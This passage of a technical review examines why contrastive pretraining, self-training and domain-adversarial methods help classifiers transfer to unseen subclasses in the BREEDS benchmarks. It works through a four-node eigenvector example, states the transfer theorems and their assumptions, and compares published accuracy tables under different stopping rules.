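where the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. Minimizing the loss therefore means approximating the graph with a matrix whose rank is at most the number of features. A standard theorem of linear algebra gives the answer: with *k* features, the best encoder uses the *k* eigenvectors of *A* with the largest eigenvalues. Feature *j* of an image is its entry in the *j*-th eigenvector times $N\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, where $\lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue. An eigenvector assigns a number to every image, and its eigenvalue is large when strongly linked images get similar numbers.

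### Four nodes

A graph with four nodes is enough to show both success and failure. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, illustrate transfer with breeds of dogs and cats, and their breeds serve well here. The labeled source has Brittany dogs and Persian cats, and the unlabeled target has bulldogs and tabby cats. Each breed is a single node. The positive-pair probabilities are 0.16 for a breed with itself, 0.05 for the same superclass across domains, 0.03 for different superclasses within a domain, and 0.01 when both differ:

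| | Brittany | Persian | Bulldog | Tabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittany | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Persian | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Bulldog | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Tabby | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Any table with this pattern has the same four eigenvectors, apart from their length:

| Direction | Brittany | Persian | Bulldog | Tabby | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
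| Constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.25 |
| Class | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.16 + 0.05 − 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.17 |
| Domain | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.16 − 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.13 |
| Mixed | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.16 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.09 |

An encoder with three features keeps the first three directions and drops the mixed one. Scaling each direction by its eigenvalue gives these feature vectors:

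| | Constant | Class | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittany | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Persian | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.72 |
| Bulldog | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| Tabby | 1.00 | −0.82 | −0.72 |

Brittanys and Persians differ only in the class feature, so a last layer that separates them with the smallest possible weights uses only that feature. This layer labels bulldogs "dog" and tabbies "cat", so its target error is 0. A domain classifier could also perfectly separate the two domains using the third feature. The two domains' features are as different as they could be, but they differ in a direction that the last layer ignores.

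If the four probabilities are instead 0.13 for a breed with itself, 0.01 for the same superclass across domains, 0.06 for different superclasses within a domain, and 0.05 when both differ, augmentation links Brittanys to tabbies five times as often as to bulldogs. The eigenvalues become 0.25 for the constant direction, 0.13 for domain, 0.11 for mixed and 0.03 for class, so a three-feature encoder drops the class direction. Only the mixed feature then separates Brittanys from Persians, and it is +0.66 for Brittanys and tabbies and −0.66 for Persians and bulldogs. The last layer therefore fits the source perfectly but gets every target image wrong.

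This is the same outcome as the swapped cats and dogs in the section on feature alignment, but the cause is different. In feature alignment, the right and wrong encoders had the same objective value, so training could produce either. In contrastive pretraining, the graph determines the features, and they fail only if augmentation links dogs to the wrong source animals.

Keeping the fourth feature does not change either result. The last layer then uses the class and mixed features together, and its score for a bulldog is proportional to the difference between their eigenvalues. That difference is 0.17 − 0.09 = 0.08 in the first case and 0.03 − 0.11 = −0.08 in the second. In both cases, it is twice the gap between the "same superclass across domains" and "both differ" probabilities. In this small example, transfer depends only on whether a target image has more links to source images of its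 own superclass than to those of the other.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Shen and colleagues prove a general version for *r* superclasses, with *n* images for each combination of superclass and domain. They draw the graph at random, and each edge exists independently with a probability that depends only on what its two images share:

- ρ if they have the same superclass and the same domain;
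- α if they have the same superclass but different domains;
- β if they have different superclasses but the same domain;
- γ if both differ.

The theorem requires ρ to exceed both α and β, and both α and β to exceed γ. The encoder has *r* + 1 features and minimizes the spectral loss exactly. The last layer minimizes the squared loss on the source plus η times its sum of squared weights, with η below (α − γ)/(8rρ). If *n* is at least of the order of $r/\min\{\alpha-\gamma,\beta-\gamma\}^2$, then with probability at least 0.999

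$$\text{target error}\le O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{poly}(r)}{\eta^4\,(\min\{\alpha,\beta\}-\gamma)^2\,n}\right),$$

where poly(*r*) is some polynomial in the number of superclasses. A companion result shows that a linear classifier on the same features can also tell source from target, with an error that shrinks as *n* grows.

The number of features comes from the same four kinds of direction as before. With *r* superclasses, one direction is constant, *r* − 1 separate the superclasses, and one separates the domains, which makes 18 on Living-17. A nineteenth feature would start to include mixed directions, which separate superclasses differently in source and target.

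The error bound has unstated constants, so it gives no number for Living-17, and Shen and colleagues call their setup "highly stylized". Three of its simplifications matter for BREEDS. First, every pair of superclasses has the same link probability, so apes are no closer to monkeys than to butterflies. Second, each superclass forms one uniform block in each domain, but the "ape" block of the Living-17 target consists of gorillas and chimpanzees, which may have few links to one another. Third, the condition that β exceeds γ should hold only if images in the same domain have something in common. BREEDS assigns subclasses to domains at random, so there is little reason to expect this, and the classifier errors that stood in for β and γ on Living-17 were close (21.4% and 19.6%). The four-node example suggests that this third condition matters least.

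Contrastive pretraining can help even when a target image is linked to the source only through other target images. In the eight-image example from the section on feature alignment, one pair of target images had no augmentation link to the source, and both standard training and DANN could mislabel it. Contrastive pretraining labels the pair correctly if an image's link to a neighbor of its own class is stronger than its links to a partner and to a neighbor of the other class combined. The eigenvector that separates the classes then has a large enough eigenvalue to be kept in the learned features, and it extends around the whole ring. In BREEDS, a gorilla photographed from behind may never share a crop with any gibbon but can still be classified correctly through its links to other gorillas that do.

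Stronger augmentation adds both correct and incorrect links between images. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives guarantees that require the augmentation graph to be connected, though not every pair of images has to be linked directly. The minimum augmentation strength that connects the graph depends strongly on the number of samples and their dimension. Living-17, with 1,300 training images per subclass, has far fewer images than ImageNet as a whole to fill the gaps between samples.

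### Testing the account on real features

If contrastive pretraining works by separating class from domain, and not by erasing the domain, source and target should remain easy to tell apart in its features. Shen and colleagues repeated on SwAV's features the test that they ran on DANN's, in which a linear classifier learns to tell two groups of augmented images apart. The errors on Living-17 in percent were:

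| The two groups differ in | SwAV features | DANN features, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 12.67 | 18.00 |
| Superclass only | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Both | 1.26 | 3.38 |

On the distance scale that Ganin and colleagues use, the domains are 1.49 apart in SwAV's features and 1.28 apart in DANN's. The domains are also farther apart in SwAV's features on DomainNet, where a classifier trained to distinguish them has an error of 7.54%, compared with 13.64% for DANN. SwAV still reached a higher target accuracy than DANN on Living-17, as the next section reports, so the smaller distance did not produce the better classifier. This doesn't contradict the bound behind DANN, which limits the target error but doesn't determine which of two encoders will have the lower error.

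Alignment may still help once the features are good. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a domain classifier to contrastive pretraining on pooled images, then freezes the encoder and fits the last layer to the source. The paper reports clear gains on Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet, but includes no BREEDS task. Its guarantee assumes that the encoded source and target have the same distribution and that each feature vector has the same label distribution in both. An encoder that maps target cats to source dogs and target dogs to source cats violates the second assumption, and nobody can check that assumption without target labels.

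Shen and colleagues also compared the class and domain directions in SwAV's Living-17 features. They trained one linear classifier to predict superclasses from labeled source images, another to predict them from labeled target images, and a third to predict the domain. They used the target labels only for this analysis. The average cosine between the class and domain classifiers' weights was 0.013 for the source and 0.016 for the target, where 0 means a right angle. The source and target classifiers' weights for the same superclass had an average cosine of 0.397.

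The right angles are weaker evidence than they look, because two random directions in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Two unrelated classifiers would therefore pass the test. The cosine of 0.397 is more informative. It is about twenty times what chance would produce, so the direction that separates apes in the source partly matches the one that separates them in the target, though the two are still about 67 degrees apart.

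Shen and colleagues also tested whether the connectivities predict accuracy. They estimated α, β and γ from classifier errors on images for the 12 source and target pairs in DomainNet, and fitted SwAV's gain over the worst source for the same target as $(\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}$. The formula explained 78% of the variance. The same kind of formula explained only 21% on average for DANN and SENTRY, so the connectivities seem to capture something specific to contrastive learning. The larger exponent is on α/γ, which fits the four-node example, but it is so large that a 5% error in estimating that ratio would double the predicted gain. Twelve pairs are also few for fitting two exponents. BREEDS doesn't allow a similar test because each task has a single source and a single target.

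On Living-17, Shen and colleagues changed the connectivity directly. For each superclass, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell augmented source images from augmented target images. They kept the four superclasses where it was right more than 70% of the time, then pretrained SwAV on three kinds of subsets of those images: the images whose domain a classifier recognized most confidently, the images it was least sure about, and random images. The first kind leaves out the images that bridge the domains. It gave the lowest target accuracy at all five subset sizes, 4% to 16% below random subsets of equal size.

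This is the closest thing to a causal test of the theory, though it covers only four of the seventeen superclasses. Choosing the most confident images may also have reduced variety. Pretraining on only the most typical gibbons and gorillas could give worse results even if links across domains had no effect, and the two controls do not rule that out.

### Where the gain comes from

Pretraining on pooled images mixes two possible benefits. The encoder might improve because it trains without labels on more varied tasks than "ape" against "monkey", or because it sees the target subclasses. Shen and colleagues separated the two by pretraining SwAV on source images only, on target images only, and on both, and then using the same source labels each time. The target accuracies, with standard training under the same strong augmentation for comparison, were:

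| Task | Standard training | Pretrained on source only | Pretrained on target only | Pretrained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 63.29 | 62.71 | 70.41 | 75.12 |
| Entity-30 | 52.52 | 52.33 | 60.33 | 62.03 |

Contrastive pretraining on the source alone gave no higher accuracy than standard training on either task. For example, an encoder that learned without labels from gibbons and orangutans is no better at recognizing gorillas as apes than one that learned with labels. The source and target contain about equally many images, so the gain of about eight points from the second column of accuracies to the third must come from which images the encoder saw, namely unlabeled images of the "unseen" subclasses.

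In practice, this means that pretraining, at least on this scale, can help a developer adapt a self-driving car to snow only if they have already collected unlabeled pictures of snow.

The target-only column also fits poorly with the connectivity theory, in which transfer depends on links between source and target images in the pretraining data. Target-only pretraining provides no such links, yet it accounts for 62% of the difference between source-only and pooled pretraining on Living-17 and 82% on Entity-30. The Entity-30 figure is more striking because the encoder stayed frozen after pretraining and so never trained on a source image. A last layer fitted to source features from that encoder still classified 60.33% of target images correctly.

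A plausible explanation is that a network trained to group gorillas, chimpanzees and other target animals has to detect fur, faces and body shapes, and these detectors also work on gibbons. That would be a property of the network and not of the graph, where each image's features can take any value. The links may then account for the rest of the gain, 4.7 points on Living-17 and 1.7 on Entity-30, though this is uncertain because pooled pretraining also uses about twice as many images.

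### Transfer to related subpopulations

HaoChen and colleagues prove a result for more general graphs, without assuming a random graph or equal link probabilities. They ask when a linear classifier trained on some clusters of images also works on related clusters, a property they call *linear transferability*. It is stronger than linear separability, which requires only that some linear classifier, possibly trained with target labels, can tell the clusters apart. The retraining experiment of Santurkar and colleagues measured separability, but a user without target labels needs transferability.

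In their setup, each superclass has one source cluster and one target cluster, such as Brittanys and bulldogs. Let the *share* of an image's links that go to some set of images be the weight of those links divided by the weight of all its links. They assume that:

- no image has more than a small share *a* of its links outside its own cluster;
- every target image has at least a share *s* of its links in the source cluster of its own superclass;
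- *s* is at least a constant times the share of links that any target image has to the source cluster of another superclass, and at least the same constant times *a*²; a constant of 8 is enough.

The links between Brittanys and bulldogs can therefore be rare, as long as they are clearly more common than the links between Persians and bulldogs. Images in the same domain don't need to have anything in common, which suits BREEDS better than Shen and colleagues' requirement that β exceed γ.

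The theories differ mainly in what the links between gibbons and gorillas have to outweigh:

| Theory | Method | Same-superclass links across domains must outweigh | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Pseudo-labels with consistency | links between superclasses within a domain, by HaoChen and colleagues' account | consistent classifier; teacher mostly right on the source |
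| Shen and colleagues | Contrastive pretraining | links between superclasses across domains | β > γ; equal link probabilities for all pairs of superclasses |
| HaoChen and colleagues | Contrastive pretraining | links between superclasses across domains, by a constant factor | few links between clusters |

HaoChen and colleagues object to the first condition with an example of photographs and sketches of dogs and cats. Shen and colleagues had found that a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats in photographs can transfer to sketches, and that one trained to tell photographs from sketches of dogs can transfer to cats. In the second task, species is the domain. A condition that ranks links within a species above links within a style, or the reverse, can explain only one of these results. Both theories of contrastive pretraining compare each kind of link with the rarest kind, between sketches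 of dogs and photographs of cats, and so allow for both results.

The classifier errors on Living-17 are in the order that all three theories require. But the error for the same superclass across domains is less than twice the error when both superclass and domain differ (36.6% against 19.6%), while the proof is known to work with a factor of 8. Small training sets probably inflated both errors, so the true ratio could be much larger.

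The resulting guarantee is

$$\text{target error}\lesssim\frac{r}{a^2\lambda^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{t\lambda}{2}\right)\quad\text{for }1\le t\le\frac{s}{8a^2},$$

where λ measures how much of the graph the *k* features miss (larger is better), the sign ≲ hides a constant factor, and *t* is a setting of the classifier. Take 17 superclasses, λ = 1/3, and the most favorable case, in which nearly all links that leave a target cluster go to the right source cluster, so that *s* is about equal to *a*. If 1% of links leave the cluster, the bound is far above 1 and says nothing. If 0.1% do, the bound is about 14% times the hidden constant. Augmentation as aggressive as SwAV's surely creates more links than that between animals, so the theorem supports the qualitative condition more than any particular accuracy.

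HaoChen and colleagues also prove a version in which the comparison has to hold only on average over a target cluster. This version also assumes that no part of a cluster is nearly cut off from the rest. Otherwise some group of bulldog photographs might have no links to anything else, and no classifier trained on the source could be accurate on it.

### A different last layer

The setting *t* belongs to a new kind of last layer, which HaoChen and colleagues call *preconditioned feature averaging*. It needs no gradient descent. For each superclass *i*, it computes the average source feature vector $b_i$, and from all the unlabeled images it computes the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb E[h(x)h(x)^\top]$. It then assigns an image to the superclass with the highest score

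$$h(x)\cdot\Sigma^{t-1}b_i.$$

With *t* = 1, this is a comparison with the class averages. A larger *t* gives more weight to the directions in which the features vary most, which are those with large eigenvalues in the graph.

The four breeds show why raising *t* helps. Suppose the encoder keeps all four features, including the misleading mixed one. With *t* = 1, the score separating dogs from cats is 0.17 + 0.09 for a Brittany and 0.17 − 0.09 for a bulldog, so the bulldog's score is 31% of the Brittany's. This rises to 56% with *t* = 2, which squares the eigenvalues, and to 74% with *t* = 3. In a real graph, *t* cannot grow without limit, because raising it is like following longer random walks along the links, and a walk that starts at a bulldog and goes on for too long is as likely to end among Persians as among Brittanys.

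To test this on BREEDS, HaoChen and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 for 800 epochs with the spectral loss on pooled source and target images, froze it, and fitted three last layers to the source. The target accuracies in percent were:

| Last layer | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Feature averaging, *t* = 1 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Feature averaging, *t* = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |

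The encoder is identical within each column, so the difference of 17 to 19 points comes from the last layer alone, without any target labels. Santurkar and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss on unseen subclasses comes from the last layer. But the logistic regression is a weak baseline, since it does worse than standard training from scratch on both tasks. Part of the difference may arise because HaoChen and colleagues fitted it to features from the end of the network instead of the usual earlier point. On Entity-30, feature averaging with *t* = 2 beat the SwAV encoder of Shen and colleagues by three points, with twice as many epochs of pretraining. On Living-17 it was three points behind, but there Shen and colleagues had trained the whole network on the source labels.

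Feature averaging with *t* = 1 was less accurate than logistic regression on the source but more accurate on the target, by 12.7 points on Living-17 and 15.9 points on Entity-30. The rules of unsupervised adaptation require choosing between the two by source accuracy, so a user who followed them would have kept logistic regression.

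## The methods compared on the same tasks

DANN, self-training and contrastive pretraining have each beaten standard training in separate experiments, but those experiments used different networks, schedules and baselines. To compare the methods directly, Shen and colleagues ran all three on Living-17 and Entity-30 with a ResNet-50 starting from random weights. SENTRY, which reinforces a prediction when several altered copies of an image agree on it, represented self-training. Standard training, DANN and SENTRY ran once with their usual augmentation and once with the stronger augmentation that SwAV uses. The target accuracies in percent were:

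| Method | Living-17, usual augmentation | Living-17, strong augmentation | Entity-30, usual augmentation | Entity-30, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.17 | 63.29 | 52.68 | 52.52 |
| DANN | 65.59 | 71.29 | 57.45 | 57.52 |
| SENTRY | 75.53 | 74.53 | 56.10 | 58.90 |
| SwAV pretraining | – | 75.12 | – | 62.03 |

Every adaptation method beats standard training on both tasks, by at least 3.4 points when the augmentation is the same. Some of the improvement on Living-17 comes from augmentation alone, which adds 3.1 points to standard training on that task but nothing on Entity-30.

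SENTRY and SwAV are effectively tied on Living-17, where they differ by 0.41 points, or 7 of the 1,700 target test images. On Entity-30, SwAV leads SENTRY by 3.1 points, or 188 of 6,000 images. The choice of test images would not explain a gap that large, but the table gives only one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. SwAV may also be at a disadvantage on Entity-30, where its encoder stayed frozen after pretraining.

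MoCo-V3, another contrastive method, reached 74.88% on Living-17 and 63.00% on Entity-30 after pretraining on the same pooled images, so the contrastive result is not specific to SwAV.

### How selection and training time change the ranking

Shen and colleagues chose the learning rates for DANN and SENTRY by accuracy on the target test images. They tried two rates for DANN and three for SENTRY, ran each for 100 epochs, and continued each method's best run for another 300. They tuned SwAV without labels, on Living-17 only, and reused nearly the same settings on Entity-30. This difference in tuning favors DANN and SENTRY. SwAV has a subtler advantage because most of its settings came from its developers' work on ImageNet, the source of every BREEDS image.

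The stopping point matters more. The figures above come from the last epoch of training, but Shen and colleagues also recorded target accuracy at the epoch with the highest source accuracy and at the epoch with the highest target accuracy. In a further experiment they gave every method the same number of epochs. The target accuracies were:

| Task and method | Last epoch | Stopped on source accuracy | Stopped on target accuracy | Equal epochs |
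|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, SENTRY | 75.53 | 79.24 | 79.94 | 60.65 |
| Living-17, SENTRY, strong augmentation | 74.53 | 76.06 | 77.18 | 69.12 |
| Living-17, DANN | 65.59 | 67.41 | 69.59 | 65.65 |
| Living-17, DANN, strong augmentation | 71.29 | 70.12 | 73.18 | 68.06 |
| Entity-30, SENTRY | 56.10 | 63.45 | 64.07 | 54.71 |
| Entity-30, SENTRY, strong augmentation | 58.90 | 61.55 | 64.10 | 56.55 |
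| Entity-30, DANN | 57.45 | 53.30 | 59.10 | 55.93 |
| Entity-30, DANN, strong augmentation | 57.52 | 53.68 | 57.82 | 56.00 |

SwAV's 75.12% and 62.03% come from its last epoch. With early stopping based on source accuracy, SENTRY beats SwAV by 4.1 points on Living-17 and 1.4 on Entity-30. Shen and colleagues write that, even with early stopping, only DANN with strong augmentation outperforms SwAV. That is true of their DomainNet results but not of either BREEDS task, where DANN scores below SwAV and SENTRY scores above it.

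SENTRY's accuracy on Entity-30 fell eight points from its best epoch to its last, losing much of its earlier gain. However, using source accuracy to decide when to stop gave an epoch within 0.7 points of the best on both tasks when SENTRY used its usual augmentation.

Source accuracy was a poor way to choose when to stop training DANN. On Entity-30, the epoch with the highest source accuracy had 53.30% target accuracy, only 0.6 points above standard training and 5.8 below DANN's best epoch. One likely reason is that DANN started from a network that had already finished standard training. If matching the features lowers source accuracy somewhat, the epoch with the highest source accuracy is one where DANN has barely changed the network. Shen and colleagues did not test this.

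The main comparison also gave DANN and SENTRY more training than SwAV. They had 500 epochs of standard training followed by 400 of adaptation, while SwAV had 400 epochs of pretraining and 100 on the source labels. To equalize the epochs, Shen and colleagues cut the initial standard training to 100–150 epochs. SENTRY's accuracy on Living-17 then fell by 14.9 points to 60.65%, about the same as that of standard training.

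The caption of their table gives the drops as 2.5 points or less, which is wrong for three of the eight results. SENTRY lost 14.9 points, SENTRY with strong augmentation lost 5.4 on Living-17, and DANN with strong augmentation lost 3.2. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that SENTRY did much worse, which they attribute to its need for a fairly accurate starting network. With equal epochs, SwAV beats the best alternative by 6.0 points on Living-17 and 5.5 on Entity-30. However, SwAV processes several crops of every image and SENTRY several altered copies, so equal epochs do not mean equal computation.

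Whether SENTRY or SwAV is more accurate therefore depends on the training budget and the stopping rule. But the better of DANN's two versions is less accurate than both SwAV and the better version of SENTRY in every column of the table, on both tasks.

### RLSbench: one set of rules for every method

*RLSbench* removes many of these differences by fixing the rules in advance. It compares 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, with 560 pairs of source and target data and more than 30,000 trained models. For each dataset, Garg and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave standard training the best accuracy on held-out source images, then used those values for every method. They took settings specific to one method from the paper that introduced it. They also used source accuracy to decide when to stop training, and applied the same strong augmentation to all methods, including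 standard training.

For BREEDS, the comparison used a ResNet-18 trained from random weights for 40 epochs, because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have been trained on the target subclasses. Each task has four test sets, one of familiar and one of new subclasses from each of the original ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The comparison also varied the proportions of the superclasses in the test data, at four levels of severity. In the most severe cases, a few superclasses can make up most of the images.

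The table shows accuracies averaged over the four test sets and all the label proportions, including the original ones.

| Task | Standard training, no augmentation | Standard training | DANN | Conditional DANN | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SENTRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 76.93 | 80.07 | 78.26 | 79.74 | 80.25 | 80.37 | 73.58 |
| Entity-30 | 62.61 | 69.83 | 67.90 | 68.51 | 69.95 | 69.10 | 58.51 |
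| Living-17 | 64.13 | 69.30 | 72.12 | 70.72 | 72.86 | 72.16 | 53.44 |
| Nonliving-26 | 54.75 | 63.95 | 61.69 | 62.53 | 62.98 | 63.60 | 44.82 |

Augmentation improved standard training by 3 to 9 points, more than any adaptation method added on top of it. The best method beat augmented standard training by 0.1 to 0.6 points on three of the tasks and by 3.6 points on Living-17. DANN beat standard training on Living-17 but was about two points worse on the other three. Batch-norm adaptation and Tent were slightly worse than standard training on all four tasks.

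These averages understate how much the methods help on unseen subclasses. Half of the test sets contain only familiar subclasses, where there is little to gain, so the average for a method that helped only on new subclasses would show about half of its benefit. Most of the averaged results also involve changed label proportions, so the averages combine the effects of both shifts. At the most severe change in label proportions, every method except Noisy Student fell below standard training across the image datasets.

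SENTRY scored 6 to 19 points below standard training on all four tasks, although it had been the best method on Living-17 when Shen and colleagues used source accuracy to decide when to stop training. Garg and colleagues found that its training was unstable, especially from random weights, and traced this to the step that raises the network's uncertainty when its predictions disagree. They had trained SENTRY from scratch, while Shen and colleagues started from an already trained network. Together with the result for equal epochs, this suggests that SENTRY can improve a good classifier but works poorly for training one from scratch.

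### Correcting for changed proportions

Garg and colleagues correct for changed label proportions by *resampling* the training images to balance the superclasses and *reweighting* the finished classifier. Reweighting first estimates how common each superclass is in the target, and then multiplies the network's probability for each superclass by that estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. With both corrections, or reweighting alone for standard training, the averages were:

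| Task | Standard training | DANN | Conditional DANN | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Entity-30 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| Living-17 | 69.9 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 64.5 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

FixMatch now beats standard training on all four tasks, though only by 0.3 to 2.0 points. It is the best method in the table on every task except Living-17, where DANN still beats it.

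Reweighting could easily have gone wrong on BREEDS. To estimate the proportions, the method measures how often the network confuses each pair of superclasses on held-out source images. It then finds the proportions that would produce the network's average predictions on the target. If $C_{ij}$ is the share of source images that have label *j* and receive prediction *i*, and $\mu_i$ is the average prediction for superclass *i* on the target, it looks for weights *w* with

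$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j\approx\mu_i,$$

where $w_j$ is the proportion of superclass *j* in the target divided by its proportion in the source. This works if the network makes the same kinds of mistakes on both domains. On unseen subclasses it makes many more.

Suppose there are only apes and bears, in equal numbers in both domains, and the network gets 95% of each right on the source. On the target, it still gets 95% of bears right but only 60% of apes. It therefore predicts "ape" for 32.5% of the target images. At the source error rates, this would happen if apes made up 31% of the target, so the method wrongly estimates that their share has fallen from 50% to 31%. After reweighting, an image to which the network gave a 60% probability of being an ape drops to 40% and is labeled "bear", which worsens the network's bias against new apes.

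This mostly did not happen. Reweighting improved standard training by 0.3 to 0.8 points on each BREEDS task. When discussing this correction, Garg and colleagues call the shift in BREEDS "benign" compared with most other image datasets in their collection. On image data overall, reweighting slightly hurt batch-norm adaptation, Tent and Noisy Student when the label proportions had changed little or not at all, but they report that it did no harm on BREEDS. They give no further reason, but errors on unseen subclasses may be spread across many superclasses, so that apes mistaken for bears roughly cancel bears mistaken for something else. The two test sets with familiar subclasses also make the average shift milder.

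Their own averages include at least one exception to "no harm", since reweighting lowered Noisy Student's accuracy on Living-17 from 72.2% to 71.1%. The original BREEDS experiments also showed that unseen subclasses can reduce accuracy by more than a little, so "benign" does not mean that the loss is small.

Garg and colleagues also found that, across the image datasets, stopping at the epoch with the highest target accuracy gave about two points more than stopping on source accuracy, as the rules require. The difference grew as the label proportions changed more. A good estimate of target accuracy made without target labels could recover some of those points, and they suggest studying such estimates as a way to choose hyperparameters. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses all four BREEDS tasks for this kind of estimation, which would complement a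 comparison of adaptation methods.

### Self-training after contrastive pretraining

*RLSbench* does not include contrastive pretraining. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg and colleagues compared it with self-training and then combined the two. The combined method pretrains the encoder with SwAV on unlabeled source and target images, trains the network on the source labels, and then continues training it with FixMatch, using the same unlabeled target images.

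The next table gives the target accuracies and repeats the figures for standard training and FixMatch alone for comparison. For reference, the last column gives results from the original BREEDS experiments, in which Santurkar and colleagues retrained the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on labeled target images.

| Task | Standard training | FixMatch | SwAV | SwAV, then FixMatch | Last layer retrained with target labels |
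|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 |

Neither method is clearly better on its own. SwAV leads by 2.9 points on Living-17, FixMatch leads by 1.4 on Entity-13, and they are within half a point of each other on the other two tasks. SwAV's gains over standard training with strong augmentation are close to those that Shen and colleagues found. On Living-17 it gained 13.8 points here and 11.8 in their study, and on Entity-30 it gained 10.3 here and 9.5 in theirs.

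The combination beats the better of the two methods by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Its gain over standard training is 73% to 88% of the sum of the two separate gains, so the gains are largely additive. On Entity-30, the combination comes close to the 72.6% that Cai and colleagues reached by running FixMatch on an encoder pretrained without labels on all of ImageNet, although they used a different random split.

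On Entity-13, the combined method beats the retrained last layer, even though that layer was trained with target labels. It can do so because it also improves the encoder, while the retrained layer uses an encoder trained only on source images. On Nonliving-26, the combined method is 14 points below the retrained layer, so a lot of information in ordinary features still goes unused there. The two studies may have used different networks and augmentations, so small differences between their results mean little.

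The benefit of combining the methods is specific to distribution shift. Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment without shift, using only source subclasses and keeping labels for 10% of the training images. On the four BREEDS datasets, FixMatch added only 0.5 to 1.4 points to SwAV.

The full benefit requires unlabeled target images in both pretraining and self-training. Averaged over the eight datasets in the study, SwAV pretraining on source images only, followed by FixMatch, was about as accurate as SwAV pretraining on source and target images without self-training.

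### Why the two methods help each other

The explanation in *Complementary Benefits* uses the model from the section on pseudo-labeling, in which one part of each input predicts the label in both domains and a second part predicts it only in the source. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and γ is the distance of each class from the boundary along the first part. The second part has *d* coordinates that all equal *y* in the source but are random noise with standard deviation σ in the target. For example, if most source photographs of gibbons and orangutans were taken in trees and most of those of bears on the ground, branches in the background would predict "ape" in the source but might predict nothing in the target.

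Standard training uses both parts because both predict the source labels. Its accuracy on the target is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma\sqrt d}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Garg and colleagues use γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *d* = 20 as their main example, which gives 52%, hardly better than guessing. The twenty noisy coordinates together outweigh the one useful direction.

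If self-training starts from this classifier, its pseudo-labels mostly reflect the noise, and training on them makes the classifier rely on the noise even more. Under their theorem with σ = 1, self-training ends near 50% accuracy if γ is below one half and is nearly perfect if γ is at least 1. By the formula above, standard training reaches 59% when γ = 1 and *d* = 20. A modest increase in starting accuracy, from 52% to 59%, is therefore enough to change the result of self-training from failure to nearly perfect accuracy. The theorem is stated informally and leaves out the exact role of *d*, so these percentages illustrate the effect and would not transfer to a real network.

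Contrastive pretraining gives self-training a better starting point. In the model, augmentation multiplies each coordinate by a random number between 0 and 1. In the target, where the second part is noisy, this makes that part vary a lot between copies of the same input, so the encoder gives it less weight than the useful part. The encoder still keeps some of the second part, because in the source it varies little and carries information. A last layer trained on source labels therefore still uses the second part to some extent, which causes errors. Since the pseudo-labels are now mostly right, self-training corrects these errors by moving the last layer toward the useful part, and reaches nearly perfect accuracy.

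The proof assumes that the noise in the target is large enough and that the useful direction suits the augmentation. Nobody has shown that BREEDS images satisfy either condition. In the model, the harmful feature is pure noise in the target, but a real feature of gibbons, such as their build, may be systematically misleading for gorillas.

Garg and colleagues tested the explanation on real networks by freezing each trained encoder and fitting two new last layers, one on labeled source images and one on labeled target images. The target-trained layer measures how good the features are, and the difference between the two layers measures how much accuracy is lost from source to target. Averaged over the eight datasets, the target-trained layer was about 14 points more accurate with contrastive pretraining than without it. Self-training changed the target-trained layer's accuracy little but substantially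 improved the source-trained layer's.

This matches the two causes of error on unseen subclasses, weak features and a badly placed last layer. Contrastive pretraining mainly improves the features, and self-training mainly helps a source-trained last layer work on the target. The averages cover all eight datasets, four of which are not BREEDS tasks, so they do not show whether this division holds for unseen subclasses alone. Contrastive features also transferred imperfectly, since a last layer trained on source labels still did clearly worse on average than one trained on target labels. Theories of connectivity predict almost no such gap when their conditions hold.

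Self-training can also damage good features. With deeper networks on the same artificial data, updating the encoder during self-training made accuracy more than 10 points lower than with contrastive pretraining alone, because the network memorized confident but wrong pseudo-labels. FixMatch's augmentation helped prevent this.

Methods that use unlabeled data do less well on some tasks from WILDS 2.0, a benchmark of shifts from real applications. Shen and colleagues cite its wildlife camera images as a case where contrastive pretraining performs poorly.

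## Pretraining on images that include the target subclasses

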